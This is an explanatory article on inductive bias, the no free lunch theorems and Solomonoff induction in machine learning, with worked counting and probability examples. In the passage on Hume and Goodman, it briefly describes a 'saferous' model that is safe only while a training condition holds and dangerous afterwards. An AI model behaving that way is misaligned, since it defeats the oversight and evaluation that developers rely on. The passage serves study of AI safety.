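# Inductive bias and the limits of general learning architectures

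## What inductive bias is

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern over another when both fit the training data. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Every such program needs an inductive bias because more than one pattern always fits a finite set of examples. The bias determines which problems the program can learn from a few examples, which require a great many, and which it never learns. It therefore bears on the practical question of whether a single architecture (the design of a model before training, including its parts, how they connect and what they can compute) can be good at all the problems that matter. A similar question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, is whether one alignment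 method could work everywhere.

### Learning from examples

In the standard setting, a learner receives inputs paired with correct outputs, the training data, and returns a rule for predicting the outputs for new inputs. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to know which papayas are tasty. The newcomer tastes a sample, notes each fruit's colour and softness, and forms a rule for the papayas still in the market. The rule's training error is the share of the sample it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new papaya wrong, which the newcomer cannot observe directly. Generalisation means being right on cases that were not in the training data.

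Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The straight line y = x passes through all three points. So does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each of them. At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. Multiplying the product by another number gives another curve through the same points, and with the right multiplier the prediction at 4 can take any value. A fourth point would eliminate most of these curves, but including an extra factor (x − 4) in the product gives new curves that fit all four points. Most people choose the line, even though the three points don't determine that choice.

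*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers a small version of this problem, with 19 possible inputs, 19 possible outputs and three observations. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the observations. At any input not yet observed, those functions divide evenly among the 19 outputs.

### Why a learner without bias can only memorise

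Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner without bias cannot go beyond what it has already seen. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

Three yes-or-no features can describe eight different objects, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those objects into two groups. Once a learner has seen the correct group for five of them, eight sortings remain possible, one for each way of sorting the other three. Each unseen object is in the first group in four of these sortings and in the second group in the other four. A learner that gives every remaining sorting equal weight can therefore repeat the five answers it was given but has no basis for classifying the other three objects.

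A rule can fit its training sample perfectly by memorising it and still predict badly. In the papaya example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that gives the right answer for each fruit in the sample and "not tasty" for everything else. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike in colour and softness, its true error is one half, the same as tossing a coin. Such a large gap between training error and true error is called overfitting.

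Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner can't avoid assuming a bias by learning one from earlier problems, because that is also a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. Past successes help only a learner that already assumes new problems will resemble old ones.

Mitchell also suggested making a bias explicit by asking what one would have to assume for the learner's predictions to follow logically. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) formalizes this by defining the inductive bias of a learning algorithm as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the training data and the new input, one can deduce the algorithm's prediction. For the three points above, one such assumption is that the function is a straight line, from which it follows that the output at 4 is 4.

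Animals also have biases, which can be useful without suiting every task. Rats learn to avoid a food whose taste or smell preceded nausea. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recount that rats did not learn to avoid a food when eating it was followed by an electric shock, even after repeated trials. They also failed to learn when a sound, rather than a taste or smell, preceded nausea. Rats' built-in expectations about what makes them ill help them avoid spoiled food but hinder them in experiments that pair food with shocks.

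### Hard and soft bias

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can choose from. Its prior is the weight it gives each function before it sees data. Each is a way to build in a bias.

A hard bias excludes some functions. A learner whose hypothesis class contains only straight lines will never return a curve, whatever the data. A soft bias leaves every function available but disfavours some of them, and enough evidence can overcome that preference.

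Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the soft kind with a high-order polynomial, which has a coefficient for each power of x. The learner minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power. In one version the penalty doubles at each step, so a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 512 times as heavily as an equal coefficient on x. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner returns that line, since it fits with the smallest penalty. If the data bend, the learner uses as many higher terms as it needs. Wilson compared three learners on artificial problems with 10 to 100 training points: a polynomial of order 2, an unpenalised one of order 15, and a penalised one of order 15. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every size of data set. He concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary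 and arguably undesirable, and that it is better to combine a flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple solutions.

That recipe still depends on a suitable preference. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a preference for low powers is disastrous on a staircase, such as the function that rounds a number down to the nearest multiple of ten, although the staircase is simple to describe. More generally, they write, a small hypothesis class protects against overfitting but may underfit, meaning that it contains no function that fits even the training data. A universal class with soft preferences avoids underfitting, they add, but then nothing guards against overfitting unless the preferences happen to match the problem. Wilson's three test problems were all smooth curves, on which his penalty should do well.

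The inductive biases of large neural networks seem to depend less on hard limits on what the networks can represent than on soft constraints within those limits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on what language models can contribute to linguistics, makes this argument. If it is right, a list of the functions an architecture can compute is a poor guide to the functions it will learn.

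### Where the bias of a neural network comes from

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. Designers influence the outcome at several points, sometimes unintentionally.

The architecture is the most visible source of inductive bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Depth is also a bias. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) associates it with the assumption that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones.

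Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into elements, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how much each element should draw on each of the others (in models that generate text, on each of the earlier ones) and mixes in information from them in those proportions. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers supply each element's position separately. A transformer thus starts with few fixed assumptions about which elements belong together, and it has to learn from data some regularities that are built into a convolutional network.

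The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is another source of inductive bias. Many different settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well, and the optimiser determines which of them training reaches. A common view is that neural networks generalise mainly because their usual optimisers, which take each step on a small random batch of examples, steer towards good solutions. Wilson disagrees, arguing that the optimiser's bias can help but isn't necessary for good generalisation. He cites experiments in which networks trained on the whole data set at every step did nearly as well. In other experiments, researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fit the training data, and the results were still competitive.

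Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as rotated photographs with their labels unchanged. The network can still represent functions that label a rotated cat as something else, but they now fit the training data badly. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists augmentation as a source of bias, along with penalties on large weights and the order of the training examples.

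Pre-training is a model's initial training on broad data, for instance predicting the next fragment of text across many texts. Developers often follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, a pre-trained transformer and one with random weights are different learners, even though they have the same architecture.

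Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a way to measure the bias a model acquires in pre-training. They fit the pre-trained model to many small artificial data sets and examine how it extrapolates from each. In one test, they trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted the paths of planets, including planets in solar systems it had not encountered. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A model with a bias towards Newton's mechanics should have needed little data to get the forces right, but the forces this model predicted followed a law that made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The test used one transformer trained only on orbits, so the result does not carry over directly to models with broader training. It does show that accurate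 prediction in pre-training does not guarantee a useful bias afterwards.

### What a badly matched bias costs

Learning theory offers a way to put a price on a bias that does not suit the problem. Take a learner whose answers are either right or wrong, n training examples drawn independently from one source, and a prior P(h) that someone fixed before looking at those examples. Let d be the risk one accepts of drawing a misleading sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis h satisfies

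true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, call this the finite hypothesis bound, and Wilson gives a short proof for any class whose members one can list. It starts from a single hypothesis, chosen in advance. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that n examples make this hypothesis look better than it is by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The next step is to set t separately for each hypothesis, so that this probability equals P(h) × d; solving for t gives the square root in the formula. Finally, the probability that any hypothesis at all exceeds its own allowance is at most the sum of these separate probabilities. Since the priors add up to no more than 1, that sum is no more than d.

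With n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, a hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) has a gap between true and training error of at most about 0.07. For a hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is about 0.59, which is useless for a yes-or-no question, where guessing is wrong half the time. Lowering this bound to 0.07 takes about 70,000 examples, since each halving of the prior adds roughly 70 to the number needed. A hard bias is the extreme case, in which a hypothesis has a prior of zero and the bound is infinite regardless of the amount of data.

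The bound is an upper limit, and the true gap may be much smaller. Wilson notes that it holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one the learner does not use, so a large value may only mean that whoever calculated it chose a poor prior. A version in Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning* shows more clearly how a poor prior affects the learner itself. In that version, the learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for a low prior. The number of examples that guarantees a result nearly as good as some target hypothesis then rises in proportion to ln(1/P), where P is the learner's own prior for the target.

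A learner cannot give every hypothesis a high prior. The priors add up to at most 1, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, and favouring one set of functions means disfavouring others. The no free lunch theorems develop this point by proving that no bias is best on every problem. The learner must also have a prior before seeing the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider priors that favour hypotheses with short descriptions, and observe that one could invent a language that describes a favourite hypothesis in 3 symbols and its rival in 100,000. The guarantee holds even for such a language, provided that it was chosen before seeing the data.

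### Three meanings of "general"

Arguments about whether one system can do everything often run together three different claims.

An architecture is general if engineers can train it from scratch for each problem and get good results. Goldblum and colleagues mean this kind of generality when they describe how neural networks replaced systems built for a single domain, and how transformers then replaced the different kinds of network used for different tasks. This success is evidence that the architecture's bias suits many problems. It doesn't show whether one set of weights could handle them all, because each training run produces its own weights.

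A trained model is general if the same weights work for every task. Wilson gives the example of a language model trained only to complete text that could forecast numerical time series, without further training, about as well as models built for forecasting. The relevant bias in such a model includes whatever it learned in pre-training, so its success may be due as much to the data as to the architecture.

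A training method is general if the same procedure gives good results across different models and purposes. Two such procedures are predicting the next element of a sequence and training on human ratings of a model's answers, a common way to align language models. The claim that a single alignment method will work everywhere is about training methods, so the spread of the transformer architecture from text to images supports it only indirectly.

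## The no free lunch theorems

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about learners that start with no assumptions about the problem. In the best-known version, all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each weighted equally. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute published the first of these theorems in the 1990s and credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler. People have since cited the theorems against particular algorithms, learning theory and the possibility of general intelligence, but not all of these arguments follow from the mathematics.

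### Counting the functions that fit

The simplest version needs only counting. Suppose a function gives one of k possible outputs for each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its outputs for m of those inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations. For any unseen input, each possible output comes from the same number of these functions, k^(n−m−1).

The proof counts the functions that fit the observations. The observations fix m of a function's n values, and each of the other n − m values can be any of the k outputs, whatever the others are, so k^(n−m) functions fit. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 values open, so k^(n−m−1) of these functions have that output, whichever output it is. Any prediction at that input is therefore right for one in k of the functions that fit the observations, however the learner arrived at it.

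In Ebtekar and colleagues' example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to predict f(0). By the formula, 19¹⁵ functions (about 15 quintillion) give each possible answer. The line f(x) = x predicts 0. But the cubic

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well. The arithmetic here is modulo 19, which means that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. At x = 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 361, which is 19 × 19, gives 9. So the cubic predicts f(0) = 9. It also disagrees with the line at every other unseen input, because 19 is prime and a product modulo a prime is zero only if one of its factors is.

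Ebtekar and colleagues argue that coming from a small hypothesis class does not favor the line over the cubic, because the cubic belongs to small classes too. This setting has only 19² = 361 straight lines but 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, so many that some will fit three points by luck. However, the cubic begins x³ − 4x² when multiplied out, and keeping those two terms while varying the other two coefficients gives another class of 361 functions. This class looks contrived because they built it after seeing the data, but it is the same size as the class of lines. A learner restricted to lines does well if the true function is the line and badly if it is the cubic, while the opposite holds for a learner restricted to the other class.

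Learning theorists often use a more refined measure of size, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. For any class and any yes-or-no function g, however irregular, reversing the answer of every function in the class wherever g answers yes produces a new class with the same VC dimension, because the reversal only reshuffles the labellings. A low VC dimension limits overfitting, but it gives no reason to choose one class over another with the same dimension.

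Ebtekar and colleagues add that testing candidates on fresh data doesn't help either. A statistician might randomly draw a function that fits the data, test it on further inputs and keep drawing until one passes. That function will still do no better than chance on inputs outside the test.

### Wolpert's average-case theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, used this kind of symmetry to compare algorithms. He measured error only on inputs absent from the training data, so memorising that data does not reduce the error. When each answer is either right or wrong, all algorithms have the same expected error on these inputs, averaged uniformly over all target functions. With two possible outputs, this average is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

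Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the reason with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. A prediction rule needs one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each outcome of the first) and four for the third, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Every rule is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three and never in one. This is because a rule's first guess, combined with a pattern of hits and misses such as hit, miss, hit, determines what happened on the first morning. That outcome determines the second guess, and so on. Each of the eight patterns therefore occurs in exactly one history, whether the rule expects the oatmeal to stay the same or to change.

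Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem can fail for other measures of error. If the outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18 and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth, a learner that always guesses 9 has an average penalty of 30, against 111 for one that always guesses 0. The first learner does better because it guesses the middle of the range, without using the data.

Wolpert's most striking example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms. The user sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest and keeps the one that does best on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each procedure is itself a rule that turns data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and on average they do equally well. Wolpert (2020) remarks in *What is important about the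 No Free Lunch theorems?* that it is hard to imagine a scientist choosing anti-cross-validation, yet nobody has written down the assumption about the world that would justify preferring cross-validation.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the input at which a function has its lowest or highest value. On average over all functions, a search that always moves downhill is no better at finding low values than one that always moves uphill, if repeat visits to the same point don't count.

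Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in reality. He uses the uniform average as a tool, and puts more weight on a formula that holds for any distribution of problems. For an algorithm's average performance, it comes to

expected performance = sum over all f of P(f) × (performance on f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting the target function f. The first factor depends only on the world and the second only on the algorithm. An algorithm does well if the functions it handles well are also the probable ones. It is not enough, Wolpert adds, to object that the real P(f) is not uniform, since a non-uniform distribution could favour either of two algorithms. He also proved a version that averages over distributions. If one algorithm beats another on some set of distributions, it loses by a corresponding amount on the rest.

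Critics have focused on the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described it as the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Each unseen label is then a fresh coin toss, and no number of examples changes the odds, so all learners are equal because none can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging over distributions doesn't solve the problem, since someone must still explain why all distributions should count equally. Wolpert thinks the users of an algorithm must justify assuming a world that suits it, whereas they think he must justify the uniform average. Their objection is a good one against the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent, but it gives no reason to trust any particular algorithm.

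### A worst-case theorem

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a no free lunch theorem for yes-or-no questions, covering any learner whose training examples number fewer than half the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a problem that some function answers perfectly but on which the learner's true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The theorem's statement does not involve an average over problems.

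The theorem's proof for m training examples uses 2m equally likely inputs, which can be labelled in 2^(2m) ways. The learner sees at most m of the inputs, so at least half remain unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Its error at that input, averaged over all labellings, is therefore one half. Since at least half of the inputs are unseen, its average error over all 2m inputs is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must give an error at least as high as this average.

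The theorem's constants follow from the expected error on that labelling, which is at least 1/4. Let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. Since the error can never exceed 1, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the theorem in Isabelle, software that checks each step of a proof.

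The lower bound on the expected error rises as the number of possible inputs grows relative to the number of training examples. An exercise in the textbook gives a bound of 1/2 − 1/(2r) when there are at least r times as many possible inputs as training examples. The bound is 0.45 for r = 10 and 0.495 for r = 100, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A learner with suitable prior knowledge can succeed on the same problem. Suppose its hypothesis class has 1,000 functions, one of which is correct, and it returns any function that fits the training data. A function with a true error above 1/8 fits m independent examples with probability less than (7/8)^m. With 67 examples, the chance that any such function in the class fits them all is below 1/7. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. With a million possible inputs, the worst-case theorem still guarantees a problem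 on which a given learner fails after 499,999 examples, while 67 examples are enough for a learner whose 1,000 functions include the correct one.

Wolpert's theorem shows that all learners perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The textbook's theorem shows that for each learner there is at least one problem that it fails and another learner can solve, so learners may still differ greatly on other problems. The textbook's theorem also counts errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, which Wolpert's excludes.

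Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer the worst-case statement that no rule using data alone does well in every situation where some such rule does well. They cite the philosopher Gordon Belot's results on predicting infinite sequences of zeros and ones. In his setting, for each computable predictor there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too. Some of these predictors are therefore better than others, but none is best.

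The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects to people using the theorem to argue that gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, cannot always be better than neural networks. Its author knows of no theoretical reason why one method could not always beat another in a setting where learning is possible. For instance, predicting the more common of two classes always beats predicting the rarer one. Experiments are needed to find out whether either gradient boosting or neural networks dominates the other on real data.

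### Learning a bias from earlier problems

Engineers usually justify a bias by its record on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that relying on this record is itself a learning problem, which a short proof shows. Suppose a learner faces a series of N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs, and has seen even the complete function for each of the first m. If we number the k^n possible functions, the series is itself a function from each position to the number of the function found there. By the earlier proof, the series that agree with the first m problems divide equally among all k^n possibilities for the next one.

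If inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, there are 19¹⁹ possible functions, about 2 × 10²⁴. Even if the function in each of the first thousand problems turned out to be a straight line, the count would give no reason to favor any function in problem 1,001.

The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those whose output equals the input survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors give the right answers for those three numbers. If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will pass a test on a new number. Selection improves these odds only if some functions were more common than others at the start.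 Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this would be the case in real biology, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

The initial bias can be very weak, however. Suppose a learner gives a prior of one in a million to the hypothesis that every function in the series is a straight line, with all lines equally likely, and the rest to the hypothesis that the functions are completely random. Any given line has a probability of 1/361 under the first hypothesis and 1/19¹⁹ under the second. Seeing one complete function that is a line therefore moves the odds from a million to one against the first hypothesis to more than a quadrillion to one in its favour. But experience can't separate hypotheses that give the same probabilities to everything observed so far. If the learner gives the same prior to "lines throughout" and "lines for ten problems, then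 cubics", the two stay equally probable until the eleventh problem.

David Hume made the underlying argument in the eighteenth century. He argued that a regularity can stop without contradiction, so logic cannot establish that the future will resemble the past, and that citing past regularities that continued assumes the very point in question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no free lunch theorems to the part about logic, since mathematics alone cannot rule out the situations in which a learner fails. The result on meta-learning resembles the part about past regularities. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added that even someone who grants that the future will resemble the past must say in what respects. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, but one first examined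 later would have to be blue to be grue. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety with the word "saferous", meaning safe while some condition that held throughout training still holds, and dangerous otherwise. Training a model on safe responses is equally training it on saferous ones. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the regress to the choice of a formal method, because any procedure for deciding when a method is adequate is open to the same doubt about its own adequacy.

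### Whether a general learner is possible

According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, some people infer from the theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about it are overblown. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also drawn on the theorems in a dispute over specialist and general systems. The inference works only if a general learner has to do well on every possible function, including the vast majority that have no pattern.

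Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, rejects that requirement in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. He argues that a learner only has to work in the actual universe, which is far more orderly than one whose atoms fell into place at random. He adds that a human brain is a physical system that learns from data, so an argument that ruled out intelligent machines in general would also rule out intelligent people. He does accept some results of this type, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which has the form of a no free lunch theorem and does prevent anyone from building a perpetual motion machine.

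Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar case in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. He describes a function whose values someone has secretly chosen by rolling a die once for each input. Knowing one value doesn't help you guess any other, and he writes that this is the whole content of the theorem. Inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is not like guessing die rolls. An AI that did the work of the entire human research community a thousand times faster would be consistent with the theorem, and Byrnes sees no reason to think even this is close to the limit.

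A learner can predict some functions perfectly and do only slightly worse than chance, on average, on the rest. In the 0-to-18 example, suppose a learner sees f(4), f(8) and f(11) and, whenever the three values lie on a straight line, predicts that line everywhere. If the true function is any of the 361 lines, the learner gets all 16 unseen values right. The theorem requires its average success over all 19¹⁹ functions to be 1 in 19, so its average over the other functions must be lower. Because there are so many of them, it is lower by only about 2 × 10⁻²².

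The loss is uneven, though. On the cubic from the first example, this learner gets all 16 unseen values wrong because the three values it has seen lie on a line. If such cubics were common among the problems it actually met, its bias would make it fail badly and often, even though its average shortfall is tiny. An opponent who knew the bias could also choose such problems on purpose, and then the worst-case theorem would matter more in practice.

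The reply from Yudkowsky and Byrnes refutes the claim that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but it leaves open whether any given architecture has the right biases for our world. A world can be orderly in many ways, and Wolpert's formula implies that a learner does well only if the order it exploits matches the order that exists. Human intelligence shows that a learner can at least do what people do, but it is not evidence that a transformer has equally useful biases, or that human biases suit the problems people find hard.

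### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile Wolpert's theorem with proofs that some learning methods are better than others by distinguishing two views of an algorithm. In the first, an algorithm is a rule that turns data alone into predictions, and every such rule has a built-in bias. In the second, which fits many standard methods, an algorithm takes both data and a model chosen by the user, such as a hypothesis class or a prior. The user therefore supplies the bias for each application, and theorists can ask whether the method uses that model well.

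Empirical risk minimisation, for example, returns the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data. For a class of F hypotheses and n independent examples, its expected true error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln F / (2n)), whatever the source of the examples. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 0.019. A learner that returns the hypothesis with the most training errors comes as close to the worst hypothesis in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation, which trains each candidate algorithm on half the data and tests it on the other half. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, its expected error is at most 0.026 above that of the best candidate, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. These guarantees give a good reason to prefer the usual methods to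 their opposites, relative to a given model or list of candidates.

These guarantees hold even under Wolpert's assumption that all labellings of the inputs are equally likely, but they are practically useless there. If the set of inputs is very large, nearly every hypothesis in a small class is wrong about half the time, so a method that finds the best hypothesis does almost no better than one that finds the worst.

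Wolpert objects to using such guarantees as a general reason to prefer an algorithm, on two grounds. First, the guarantees usually include inputs from the training data when counting errors. Second, they treat the target function as given and average over possible data sets, whereas in practice we have the data and don't know the target. He argues that getting from one to the other requires an assumption about P(f). Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the first objection by citing a 2006 analysis by Roos and colleagues, who found that the two ways of counting errors give nearly the same result in many realistic settings. The second objection is part of an old and unsettled dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians.

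Even on Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view, a guarantee relative to a model is of little use if every hypothesis in the model is bad, because the method can then only find a bad one. The guarantees also assume that future cases come from the same source as the training examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the user must justify these choices by earlier inferences, which rest on assumptions of their own, and that this regress ends in Hume's problem. They add that deep learning fits their scheme less neatly than older methods, because its model is harder to separate from its method.

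### Naming the assumptions

The theorems imply that anyone who wants to explain why a learner generalises has to say which functions it favours and why the problems it is given tend to involve such functions. Otherwise, the explanation would apply just as well in a world where the learner fails.

Large enough neural networks can approximate practically any function, but this does not explain their success, though people often cite it as the reason. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can do the same. The ability to represent every function explains how a network can fit its training data, but not which of the fitting functions it will learn. Wolpert's 1996 paper shows that even low training error, a low VC dimension and a large training set together do not make low error on unseen inputs probable without an assumption about the target.

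Goldblum and colleagues state their assumption that real data tend to have short descriptions, as do the functions that neural networks favour. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask which language the descriptions are short in and why that language should be the right one. If the preference is justified only by its past success, the result on meta-learning applies to it. They propose starting from Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs, and letting those programs use all the information the learner already has.

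## Solomonoff induction, a general learner in theory

Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over all possible computer programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. In theory, over a long enough sequence, it predicts almost as well as any program. However, no computer can run it, and which programs count as short depends on the programming language.

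### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a language with eight basic instructions, in which the program +[.++] prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The first plus sign raises a memory cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat the instructions between them as long as the cell is not zero. Inside the brackets, the full stop prints the number in the cell and the two plus signs add 2 to it. Each instruction takes 3 bits, so the program takes 18 bits. A program that stopped after a million numbers would have to be somewhat longer, but still far shorter than its output.

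Most sequences of bits have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these sequences has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

### A weighted mixture of experts

Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. Its log loss on a bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the value that occurred. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 2 bits when p is 1/4. The total loss on a sequence x is log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that the predictor ν gave to the bits of x.

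Now take a list of predictors, called experts, and give each a positive weight w_i, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of these experts is the predictor

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the experts' predictions. Each expert's weight is its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the earlier bits, so experts that have predicted well so far count for more.

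The regret of the mixture is how much more it loses than a given expert. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w_iν_i(x) for every i. It follows that

regret against expert i = log₂(ν_i(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w_i)

This holds for every sequence of any length, even if an opponent chooses the bits. For example, suppose two experts start with equal weights, and one always gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 while the other always gives it 0.5. After ten 1s, the first expert has lost 1.52 bits and the mixture 2.52 bits. The first expert now has 99.7% of the weight, so the regret is just under its limit of log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

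### Every program as an expert

Solomonoff induction uses this mixture with every program as an expert, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The language must be one where no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program's weight is then the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. No two programs can come from the same tosses, so the weights add up to at most 1. The regret against any program is at most log₂(1/2^(−ℓ)) = ℓ, which is the program's length in bits.

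Suppose a 100-bit predictor predicts every bit of a sequence with certainty and is always right. Solomonoff induction's total loss is then at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. It loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. Over a million predictions, the average loss is at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

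Against a rival predictor whose program is a million bits long (about 125 kilobytes), total regret is at most a million bits. Assigning probability 1/2 to every bit also loses a million bits on a million-bit sequence, so the guarantee is useful only for much longer sequences. After a billion predictions, the average regret is at most 0.001 bits per prediction.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the predictor's total error when the data come from a random process that a program can simulate. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most K ln 2, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process. If K is 100 bits, the limit is about 69. Because the limit is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

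This is consistent with the no free lunch theorems, because on most sequences every short program predicts badly. Low regret then means only that the mixture predicts about as badly as those programs.

### Why no computer can run it

Calculating the mixture exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually output the data, which is impossible in general because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print anything more. One can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each program that prints the data, so the estimate of ξ(x) only rises towards its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as they improve. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that users have to decide when to stop running the programs. If they follow a computable rule, the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

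Even the approximation is very slow. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version that splits its computing time among programs according to their length. It can perform about as well as any short, fast program, but its running time grows exponentially with that program's length. For a 100-bit program, the running time is multiplied by about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

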